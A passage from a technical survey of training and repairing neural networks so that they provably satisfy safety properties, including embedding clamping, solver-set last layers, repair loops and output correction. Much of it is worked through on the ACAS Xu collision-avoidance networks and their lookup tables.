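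After a stage of training, Trainify builds a finite model of which boxes can follow which. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a model, then tests the required properties, such as "the system never enters an unsafe state" and "the system eventually reaches the goal". If a property fails, the checker returns the boxes where it fails, and Trainify splits them and resumes training. The process ends when all properties hold.

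When Trainify finds a counterexample, it changes the boxes, and the network continues to learn from the reward as usual. Trainify can therefore handle properties of whole sequences of states without a differentiable loss for them, but the network still has to learn safe behaviour from the reward. CT-BaB instead adds the violation to the loss and uses its gradient to update the weights.

On six standard control tasks, controllers trained with Trainify were easier to verify than conventionally trained ones and earned similar or higher rewards. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024), however, lists inefficient training, difficult deployment, and weak results on both properties and rewards among the problems with verification during training, and proposes its own framework as a replacement.

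## Guarantees from weight projection, repair and output correction

PGD projects an input back onto the region after every step. Projecting the network's weights or its output onto a permitted set can guarantee that the safety property holds.

| What moves | Permitted set | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| the input | inputs that satisfy P | at every search step | a valid candidate counterexample |
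| the weights | weights for which the property holds | during training | a proof for every input |
| the output | outputs that satisfy Q | whenever the network runs | this output satisfies Q |

Weight projection is the hardest of these. After a gradient step produces weights θ, the program would have to find the nearest weights θ′ for which Q(f(x)) holds at every x in the region. This condition covers infinitely many inputs, and checking it for even one set of weights is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

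### Clamping the embedding

Francobaldi and Lombardi make the projection manageable by changing the network. They split it into a linear last layer g and everything before it, h, whose output is called the embedding. Two small extra models compute a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each embedding value, and the network clamps the embedding between them:

z = max(l(x), min(u(x), h(x)))

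The output is g(z). Whatever h computes, z lies in the box between l(x) and u(x), so a solver can ignore h and look for an input x in the region and any z in that box for which g(z) breaks the postcondition. If no such pair exists, the property holds for every input. If one exists, the network may still be safe, because h may never produce that z. The check is therefore conservative. When the bounds and conditions are all linear, a solver can run this check in polynomial time, however large h is.

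Training works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the data loss.
2. Search for the pair (x, z) that breaks the postcondition by the most.
3. Store z, and move the weights of g to the nearest values for which every stored z satisfies the postcondition.
4. When ordinary training has converged, repeat steps 2 and 3 without gradient steps until the solver finds no pair or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

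A conservative check can force changes to a network that already satisfies the property. Suppose there is one embedding value z, the output is wz + b with w = 1 and b = 0, and the output must be at most 1. The bounds on z are 0 and 2, but h never exceeds 0.9 inside the region, so the property already holds. The solver still returns z = 2, where the output is 2, and the projection must find the nearest w and b with 2w + b ≤ 1. Projecting onto this half-space gives w = 0.6 and b = −0.2, which unnecessarily lowers the output at z = 0.9 from 0.9 to 0.34. Training can avoid this by lowering the upper bound on z to 1, which is why the bounds are trainable.

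Francobaldi and Lombardi tested SMLE on random linear properties, on forecasts whose consecutive values must not jump too far, and on labels that exclude each other. Every model passed the final check, although the two have not proved that the projection loop always converges. They also compared SMLE with two simpler methods. When they corrected only the training labels, the networks broke the property on more than half of the test examples in the worst cases. Correcting each prediction afterwards gave the same guarantee as SMLE, but for the exclusive labels it made predictions up to 8,192 times slower, while SMLE made them about twice as slow. SMLE's accuracy was usually close to that of both methods. Its guarantee does not yet account for floating-point errors.

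### Comparing two inputs

The 2025 successor, *SMiLE*, adds global robustness, monotonicity and individual fairness. Monotonicity requires the output not to fall when an input rises, and individual fairness limits how much the output may change when only a protected attribute, such as race, changes. Each of these properties compares two inputs, so the solver searches for two inputs and two embeddings at once. This is practical because the search still leaves out h.

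The old training method failed on these properties. Adjusting only the last layer was not enough, and the lower and upper bounds tended to swap places, which blocked most of the gradient. *SMiLE* therefore trains in three phases. Pretraining fits the data and keeps the bounds in order. In the main phase, the weight of the violation in the loss rises for as long as the violation persists. In the last phase, training drops the data and removes the remaining counterexamples while keeping the last layer and the bounds close to their trained values. If a violation survives, the solver can compute an upper limit on its size.

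All the models reached zero violation. In one test, networks had to recognise the digit zero, and their score could change by at most ε when no pixel changed by more than δ. If the score is further than ε from the decision threshold, no such change can alter the answer, so comparing that distance with ε is enough to certify it. With δ = 0.1, the networks' answers were correct and certified on 90.6% of 1,000 images. Networks trained on bounds around each image reached 99.0%, but certifying all the images took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.03, and this kind of training covers only inputs near the training images.

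### Setting the last layer with a solver

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) also enforces the property in the last layer, but uses a solver to choose that layer's weights directly. The weights must satisfy the property and, as far as possible, softer conditions such as "the prediction for this example is within e of its label". The solver searches only near the previous weights, in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent trains the other layers.

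The last layer normally receives the embedding but not the input, so it cannot determine whether the precondition holds. Goyal and colleagues copy the relevant inputs directly to the last layer and use interval arithmetic to bound the rest of the embedding. Each gradient step on the earlier layers changes those bounds and invalidates the guarantee, so the program saves the network before each step.

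In one task, a network predicts five household expenses whose sum must stay below the household's income. When the network was trained with a penalty in the loss, 93.5% of its test predictions obeyed the constraints, but a verifier found a counterexample within 0.1 of 97% of the data points. DeepSaDe, which uses a solver instead of the penalty, had no counterexamples. Its mean squared error was 38.4, compared with 30.5 for the penalty method, and it took 28 hours to train instead of four minutes. Across the study's five tasks, DeepSaDe took roughly 10 to 500 times as long to train as the alternatives.

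Neither SMLE nor DeepSaDe has been tried on ACAS Xu, where property 3 would expose a limit they share. Suppose an intruder passes 1,650 feet to the left of the ownship in the opposite direction, and in a second, otherwise identical encounter it passes on the right. COC is a sensible advisory in both. The average of the two encounters has the intruder dead ahead, in the middle of the property 3 box. If the bounds on the embedding are constant or linear and do not cross, the average of the two embeddings lies within the bounds for that head-on encounter. Because the last layer is linear, the scores at this average embedding are the averages of the two sets of scores. If the network advises COC in both encounters, COC therefore has the lowest score here too, and the conservative check reports a violation regardless of the network's actual output for the head-on encounter. A network that passes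 the check can thus advise COC on at most one side. Bounds computed by small ReLU networks, which *SMiLE* uses for fairness, avoid this limit but make the solver's problem harder.

### Repairing a finished network

Repair starts from a trained network and leaves its structure alone. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, alternate between searching for counterexamples and retraining. A global optimiser looks for the input in the box with the lowest value of the satisfaction function. Retraining then minimises

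(data loss) + Σ μᵢ max(0, −s(xᵢ))

where s(xᵢ) is the satisfaction function at counterexample xᵢ and μᵢ starts at 1. If a counterexample survives a round of retraining, its μᵢ doubles. When the optimiser finds nothing more, a verifier checks the whole region and either proves the property or returns a counterexample, and in that case the loop continues.

The tests covered 36 ACAS Xu cases, each with a three-hour limit. The original networks labelled random inputs to provide both the retraining data and the accuracy test data. The table compares SpecRepair with nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, and with DL2 training.

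| Method | Repaired | Not repaired | Undecided | Timed out | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |

A fourth method, which uses a verifier to find the smallest change in the weights, timed out on every case.

All 28 of SpecRepair's successes are on property 2, which accounts for 33 of the 36 cases. Property 2 requires only that COC not score worst, so a repair can move COC up a place without changing the best advisory anywhere, which makes high accuracy easy to keep. The other three cases are property 7, property 8 and a combination of five properties. Properties 7 and 8 restrict the best advisory, and neither SpecRepair nor nRepair repaired any of the three cases.

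### When repair loops end

Boetius and colleagues prove that if a repair loop stops, its weights are a (local) optimum for the data loss among all weights that satisfy the property. The loop always stops for a linear model on a box, because the worst input is always at one of the box's finitely many corners. The same holds for a single ReLU neuron. For an unbounded region, they construct a network on which the loop can run forever. It is not known whether the loop always stops for a whole network on a bounded region, which is the case that matters for ACAS Xu. In that case, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move after each repair.

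The choice of counterexample can also determine whether the repair loop ends. Consider the network f(x) = θ − x for x between 0 and 1, with a required output of at least 0 and a loss of |θ|. Only θ ≥ 1 is safe. If the verifier returns the worst input, x = 1, the next repair sets θ to 1 and the loop ends. A verifier that stops at any counterexample could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so θ approaches 1/2 and the loop never ends.

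A margin removes the problem in this example. If each repair must raise the output at the stored inputs to at least m, every new counterexample lies more than m beyond the previous one, and the loop ends after about 1/m rounds. The argument also applies to any network whose output changes at a limited rate, because a bounded region can hold only finitely many points separated by a minimum distance. But repair can increase the weights, which allows the output to change faster.

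In practice, repair loops that use arbitrary counterexamples do end. On their ACAS Xu cases, Boetius and colleagues found that stopping the verifier at the first counterexample usually made repair faster, even though it often took more rounds. Repair of an image classifier was much faster when they searched with PGD first and called the verifier only when PGD found nothing.

### Correcting the output

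Leino and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and add a self-correcting layer after the last one. For each input, the layer does the following:

1. Test the input against every precondition and collect the postconditions that apply.
2. If the scores already satisfy them, return the scores unchanged.
3. Otherwise, list the ways to satisfy all of them, each a set of requirements of the form "advisory a scores better than advisory b".
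4. Discard any set that contains a cycle, such as a better than b and b better than a, and prefer sets that allow the network's own best advisory to stay best.
5. Rearrange the five scores among the advisories to match the chosen set.

Suppose COC scores 0.2 at an input in the property 3 box, and the best turn, strong left, scores 0.4. The layer has to put some turn ahead of COC, which it could do by swapping these two scores.

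This works for any weights because the layer checks each output as the network produces it. If the postconditions at an input contradict each other, the layer gives no answer. Leino and colleagues also prove a guarantee they call transparency: the layer keeps the network's chosen advisory whenever some permitted order ranks it first. So if the correct advisory is always permitted, the correction never turns a right answer into a wrong one. On a graphics processor, the layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input for the ACAS Xu networks and 0.82 milliseconds for an image classifier with 24 million weights and a different set of constraints.

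Reordering scores suits postconditions about order. Other methods project the output onto the nearest permitted point. *Pinet* (2025) does this for convex sets that may depend on the input. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) iteratively adjusts the output to satisfy nonlinear constraints to any chosen tolerance, under certain regularity conditions. The outputs that property 3 permits do not form a convex set. If strong left narrowly beats COC in one output and weak left narrowly beats it in another, COC may beat both in the average of the two. A program would therefore first have to choose a turn, then project onto the half-space where that turn beats COC. In the example, choosing strong left gives strong left and COC the same score, 0.3, so the program also needs a margin to break the tie.

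### The comparison with ART

On nine of the ten properties, Leino and colleagues compared their corrected networks with ART, which trains on bounds over the region. Both methods made all 45 networks safe. ART's mean accuracy was 94.4% for the 36 networks with known violations and 94.3% for the other nine, while the corrected networks scored 100% in both groups.

ART's accuracies look too low for this comparison. They match the figures Lin and colleagues report for ART without splitting, which did not make every network safe. ART with splitting made every network safe and was about two points more accurate, so the fair difference is about four points rather than six.

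The original networks labelled the 5,000 uniform test points, so they score 100% by definition. A corrected network can score lower only if the layer changes the best advisory at a test point. The layer never acts for properties 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, because the original networks already satisfy them, and property 2 never requires a different best advisory. Only property 7 on N1,9 and property 8 on N2,9 can therefore lower the score. The other 43 networks would score 100% after correction on any test set labelled this way.

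For the remaining two properties, 7 and 8, the score depends on where the test points fell. Leino and colleagues report that none of the test points violated a property that would have forced a new advisory. Property 7 covers the whole input space, so this result implies, at 95% confidence, that violations fill less than 0.06% of the space. Property 8 covers only about 0.1% of the space, so around five test points would have fallen in its region, and five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% there.

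The result is correct, but it mostly follows from the choice of labels. A corrected network keeps all the original's other mistakes, including its disagreements with the lookup table, and this test counts them as right answers. ART changes the weights everywhere, and its score drops whenever its answer differs from the original's, even if the new answer is better.

### What is left for training

If a layer that needs little computation can make any network satisfy property 3, the network does not have to be trained on the property to satisfy it. Training still affects how good the output is within the permitted set. The layer uses the network's scores to choose among the turns, so the quality of its choice is limited by the labelled examples used to train those scores.

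The correction also applies only inside the region. An intruder at 1,801 feet is outside the property 3 box, so the layer allows COC. The box is only 300 feet deep and the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross it in at most 0.16 seconds. If the network runs once a second, most head-on encounters never produce an input inside the box, so the layer never acts. A trained network may also advise a turn just outside the box, since its scores change continuously, but this isn't guaranteed. An engineer could get the same effect more reliably by widening the box that the layer uses.

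Properties that compare two inputs are a stronger reason to train. The layer processes one input at a time, so it cannot limit how much the network's outputs differ between two nearby encounters. *SMiLE* can, because it fixes the weights before the network is used.

One could also train the network with the layer in place. Leino and colleagues tried a simple version and found no clear advantage over adding the layer afterwards. The gradients may be partly why. In the example, the layer gives strong left the score that the network computed for COC. If the label is "strong left", the data loss lowers that score further, which makes the network favour COC even more before correction. Projection onto a half-space has a different problem. It changes raw scores of 0.2 for COC and 0.4 for strong left to 0.3 each, and does the same to 0.1 and 0.5, so the loss doesn't push the network to shrink the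 violation. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes convergence as poorly understood when such a layer changes the output a lot.

Better training can also make the correction smaller. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) combines networks for simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X with a table that stores the right advisory for every grid point where the network is wrong. The networks were right on at least 97% of the points. For the horizontal system, the combination cut the total size by almost three orders of magnitude. The table can correct any network, but a less accurate one needs a larger table, so training determines whether the system fits into an aircraft's memory. The guarantee covers only the grid points. An earlier version used a verifier to check whole boxes between the grid lines and stored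 every box it could not confirm, so its guarantee also covered the inputs between grid points.

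## When the property and the training data disagree

Every training method described so far enforces the formula it is given, even if the formula is wrong. For ACAS Xu, the labels come from lookup tables derived from the designers' model of encounters, and the properties come from engineers' judgement. The model can have the wrong probabilities or costs, and an engineer can overlook a case.

Katz and colleagues settled such disagreements case by case. They accepted the networks' behaviour over property 2, but planned to retrain the network that violated property 8.

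### Checking the tables themselves

Boniol and colleagues published an exact check of the tables in April 2026. For each of the five tables, they wrote every entry's grid position as 30 bits and built one binary decision diagram per advisory. Each diagram is a graph that tests one bit at a time and ends in "true" for exactly those entries where the table chooses that advisory, and in "false" for the rest. Because identical parts of a diagram are stored only once, this reduced each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes.

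To check a property, they looked for table entries in the input region where the chosen advisory breaks the postcondition. Each such entry is a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds at every grid point. The last column of the table gives the previous advisories for which Katz and colleagues originally stated the property.

| Property | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Original scope |
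|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails | all five |
| 2 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails | the four turns |
| 3 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | all five (COC only up to τ = 40) |
| 4 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | all five (COC only up to τ = 40) |
| 5 | holds | holds | fails | holds | fails | COC |
| 6 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | COC |
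| 7 | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds | COC |
| 8 | – | holds | – | – | – | weak left |
| 9 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | weak right |
| 10 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | strong left |

Five of the ten failures lie outside the original scope: property 2 after COC, and all the failures of properties 5 and 7. Boniol and colleagues correctly object that the 2017 paper does not explain its choice of networks. But the scope may matter, because property 5 requires a strong right turn from an aircraft that was not turning, and an aircraft already turning right may need a different advisory.

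The check also seems to have kept part of the scope. Property 5 requires "strong right" in a box that lies inside the region of property 7, which forbids strong turns. Both hold on the COC table, even though property 5's box must contain grid points, since the property fails on two other tables. The two checks must therefore have used different values of τ, presumably 0 and 100 seconds as in the original statements.

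"Holds" also refers only to grid points. In operation, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point, so a state inside the box may get the advisory for a point outside it. If the table's 39 values of θ are evenly spaced, an intruder at θ = 0.2, on the edge of property 5's box, gets the advisory stored for θ = 0.165, which the check did not cover.

### Score properties on tables without scores

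The other five failures concern properties 1 and 2. Property 1 limits COC's score to 1,500, and property 2 requires that COC not have the highest score. The diagrams store only the chosen advisory, so they cannot represent either requirement, and Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they checked these properties.

The two properties have the same input region and gave the same result on all five tables. This would happen if the check had replaced both postconditions with "the advisory is COC". *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) is a precedent, since it uses the region of property 1 but requires the network to advise COC. That wording appears in a version of the paper that had already corrected its ACAS Xu properties in an erratum.

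If this guess is right, the results mean something different from what the table suggests:

- A table that always advises COC in the region satisfies property 2, because the lowest score is not also the highest. The two "holds" results for property 2 would stand.
- A table that sometimes advises a turn there may still satisfy property 2, because COC could have the second-lowest score. The failures would not stand.
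- Neither result would settle property 1. COC could be the best advisory with a score of 1,600, or the second best with a score of 100.

Boniol and colleagues report that every counterexample was a genuine violation in the original tables, which contain the scores. If that check compared the scores, the reported failures stand. Either way, properties 3 to 10, which concern the chosen advisory, hold on every table within their original scope.

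The result for property 2 is also relevant to the decision to accept its violation. At least 17 of the 18 networks whose previous advisory was a weak turn violate it, while the two corresponding tables satisfy it. Katz and colleagues attributed the violations to the networks' bias towards repeating the previous advisory. If the tables do not rank COC last in these cases, some of the violations may be approximation errors. For a slow intruder ten miles away, the scores may be so close that a small error can put COC last.

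### What average accuracy hides

Boniol and colleagues compared five networks with the tables, and the networks agreed with them far less often on turns than on COC. The table gives the figures for each network. Its last column is a calculation that assumes 90% of the entries are COC. The paper does not give the true share.

| Previous advisory | Agreement on COC entries | Agreement on turn entries | Average if 90% are COC |
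|---|---|---|---|
| COC | 97.8% | 57.4% | 93.7% |
| Weak left | 96.6% | 70.0% | 93.9% |
| Weak right | 92.3% | 68.5% | 89.9% |
| Strong left | 98.5% | 59.6% | 94.6% |
| Strong right | 98.2% | 59.9% | 94.4% |

A program that always answered COC would score 90% on this average and never advise a turn. The network for "weak right" would score slightly lower. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety when one label dominates, and researchers should report agreement on turns separately. The same applies to the mean accuracy of 96.1% that Lin and colleagues report for ART. If 90% of their test points were COC, the networks could reach that figure with errors on 39% of the turns.

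The turn figures may overstate the danger, however, because they count a weak left turn in place of a strong left turn as an error, just like COC in place of a turn. Each network was also trained for a single value of τ, and the paper does not say whether the test entries were limited to that value.

### Which side wins in training

Suppose a property forbids COC in some region, but the labels there give COC a score that is lower than the best turn's score by d. Let p be the share of training points in the region, λ the weight of the data loss and v the lead that COC keeps after training. With squared error, the cheapest way to reduce the lead is to raise COC's score and lower the turn's by the same amount, so training minimises

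λp(d − v)²/2 + (1 − λ)v

The minimum is at v = d − (1 − λ)/(λp), or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.5 and d = 4, the result depends on p as follows:

| Share of training points in the region | Lead COC keeps | Property satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | no |
| 50% | 2 | no |
| 25% or less | 0 | yes, at the boundary |

The calculation assumes that the network can change its scores in the region without affecting them elsewhere. If so, the network will follow the property rather than the data wherever data are sparse, even if the property is wrong. The mistake would hardly affect average accuracy, because few test points lie in the region. In large regions, a wrong property lowers accuracy, which may explain some of the accuracy losses measured in training. For a small region, an engineer should therefore check the property against individual table entries before training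 on it.

If the labels satisfy the property, the two losses do not conflict, and the property loss also trains the network at inputs between the data points. Properties 7 and 8 are the best examples in ACAS Xu. The tables satisfy both within their original scope, but the corresponding networks violate both. Property 7 covers about nine million table entries for τ = 100, so a lack of data does not explain its violation. The errors may lie between grid points, or they may have added too little to the average loss for training to remove them.

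The labels can conflict with property 8 even though the table agrees with it. In the ART and SpecRepair experiments, the labels come from the original networks, so at any input where a network violates property 8, the label violates it too, and the trade-off above applies.

### Properties that conflict with each other

Two properties can also contradict each other. If someone applied all ten to every network, property 5 would require "strong right" for inputs where property 7 forbids it, and no network could satisfy both. The original properties avoid this conflict because these two apply to different networks.

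Widening a property's scope can cause a less obvious problem. The benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe applies properties 3 and 4 to all 45 networks, including the one for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 100. On that network, property 3 rules out COC for a head-on intruder, and property 7 rules out both strong turns. Only the two weak turns remain, although the aircraft will pass each other in about one second and stay vertically separated for 100 seconds. A network trained on this set of properties would probably learn an unnecessary turn. The table check does not settle this, because it is unclear which values of τ it covered for property 3.

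A program can look for conflicts before training. For each group of properties that apply to the same network, it intersects their boxes and checks whether some output meets all the postconditions. Checking only pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one property allows only COC or weak left, a second only weak left or weak right, and a third only COC or weak right. Each pair has an advisory in common, but no advisory satisfies all three.

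Regions that nearly touch can also be a problem, because the network's scores change continuously. If COC must lead by at least m in one region and trail by at least m in another, the lead must change by at least 2m across the gap between them. With a margin of 10 points and a gap of 10 feet, the slope must average at least two points per foot. A network can learn such a slope, but steep slopes widen the bounds that certified training computes.

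### Regions that no real state reaches

Property 5 applies when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and the aircraft have no vertical separation. The closed-loop analysis by Clavière and colleagues counts any distance below 500 feet as a collision. By that definition, the aircraft have already collided when property 5 applies, so a controller that prevents collisions never enters the property's input region. The 500-foot limit is a safety convention, though, and good advice still matters when two aircraft are 400 feet apart.

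Training on an unreachable region can reduce accuracy on inputs that do occur, and proving the property there does not make the system safer. Reachability analysis can identify such regions by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach under the model's assumptions. If a property's region does not overlap this set, the system cannot reach the region under those assumptions. If they overlap, the region may still be unreachable, because the set can also include states the system never reaches.

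The assumptions limit what an engineer can conclude. Clavière and colleagues find the regions of properties 1 to 5, 9 and 10 unreachable only because their model fixes the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second. The reachable set also depends on the network. A weight update can make the system reach a region it previously avoided, so it is unsafe to drop a property because the old network never reached its region. If the precondition were limited to reachable states, it would depend on the network, and training could satisfy the property by changing which states are reachable.

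### Properties inferred from a trained network

One can extract a property from a network that already works well instead of writing it by hand. Gopinath and colleagues fix a postcondition, such as "the advisory is COC", and look for a precondition that guarantees it. They rely on the network being linear across inputs that turn the same ReLUs on (positive output) and off (zero output).

Their example network has inputs x₁ and x₂. The first hidden layer computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The second computes ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b). The score for class 1 is the first of these values minus the second, the score for class 2 is its negative, and the higher score wins. If a is on and b is off, the second layer gives 0.5a and 0, so class 1 wins. This yields the property

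x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 ⇒ class 1

Decision trees trained on the ACAS Xu network N1,1's activations for 384,221 labelled inputs found on/off patterns that predict each advisory. One pattern in the fifth hidden layer, for COC, covered 109,417 inputs and yielded 3,600 input properties, all proved with Reluplex at about a minute each. Boxes fitted inside the resulting regions make them easier for people to read. In one box, the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, to the left and behind, the ownship's speed is 414 to 507 feet per second, and the advisory is COC. Domain experts confirmed some of these properties as valid and new. Another property, for "strong left", has its bounds on θ printed in the wrong order, from −0.314 to −3.14, so its region is empty as written.

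Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, also work backwards from the output. Quantifier elimination removes variables from a logical formula and leaves an equivalent condition on the remaining ones. For one input to N1,1, they calculated that the normalised inputs could move by 0.0046 in every coordinate before COC's score changed by more than 0.000003. The calculation took 4.5 seconds after an earlier pass had simplified the network.

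An inferred property cannot correct the network it came from. The network already satisfies the property on every input, so there are no counterexamples to train on, and the violation and its gradient are zero. If the network is wrong in the region, enforcing the property requires the network to keep the error. For example, Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a handwritten 1 that the network read as a 2 and derived a box of similar images around it, all of which the network also reads as 2. The network satisfies the property "every image in this box is a 2", but the property is false because the original image is a 1.

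A property's origin is not always clear. Katz and colleagues do not explain why the limit in property 1 is 1,500. Ren and colleagues calculated that COC's score on N1,1 is at most 1,453 in that property's input region. If someone chose 1,500 by looking at the networks' scores, property 1 partly describes the networks, and it would not be surprising for a table to violate it.

Inferred properties are useful once someone has checked them against another source. If an expert rejects a property, they can replace its postcondition, which in the digit example means requiring "1" throughout the box, and then train the network to stop violating the corrected property. If they accept it, they can add it to the training loss when the network has to learn something else, so that retraining doesn't undo correct behaviour.
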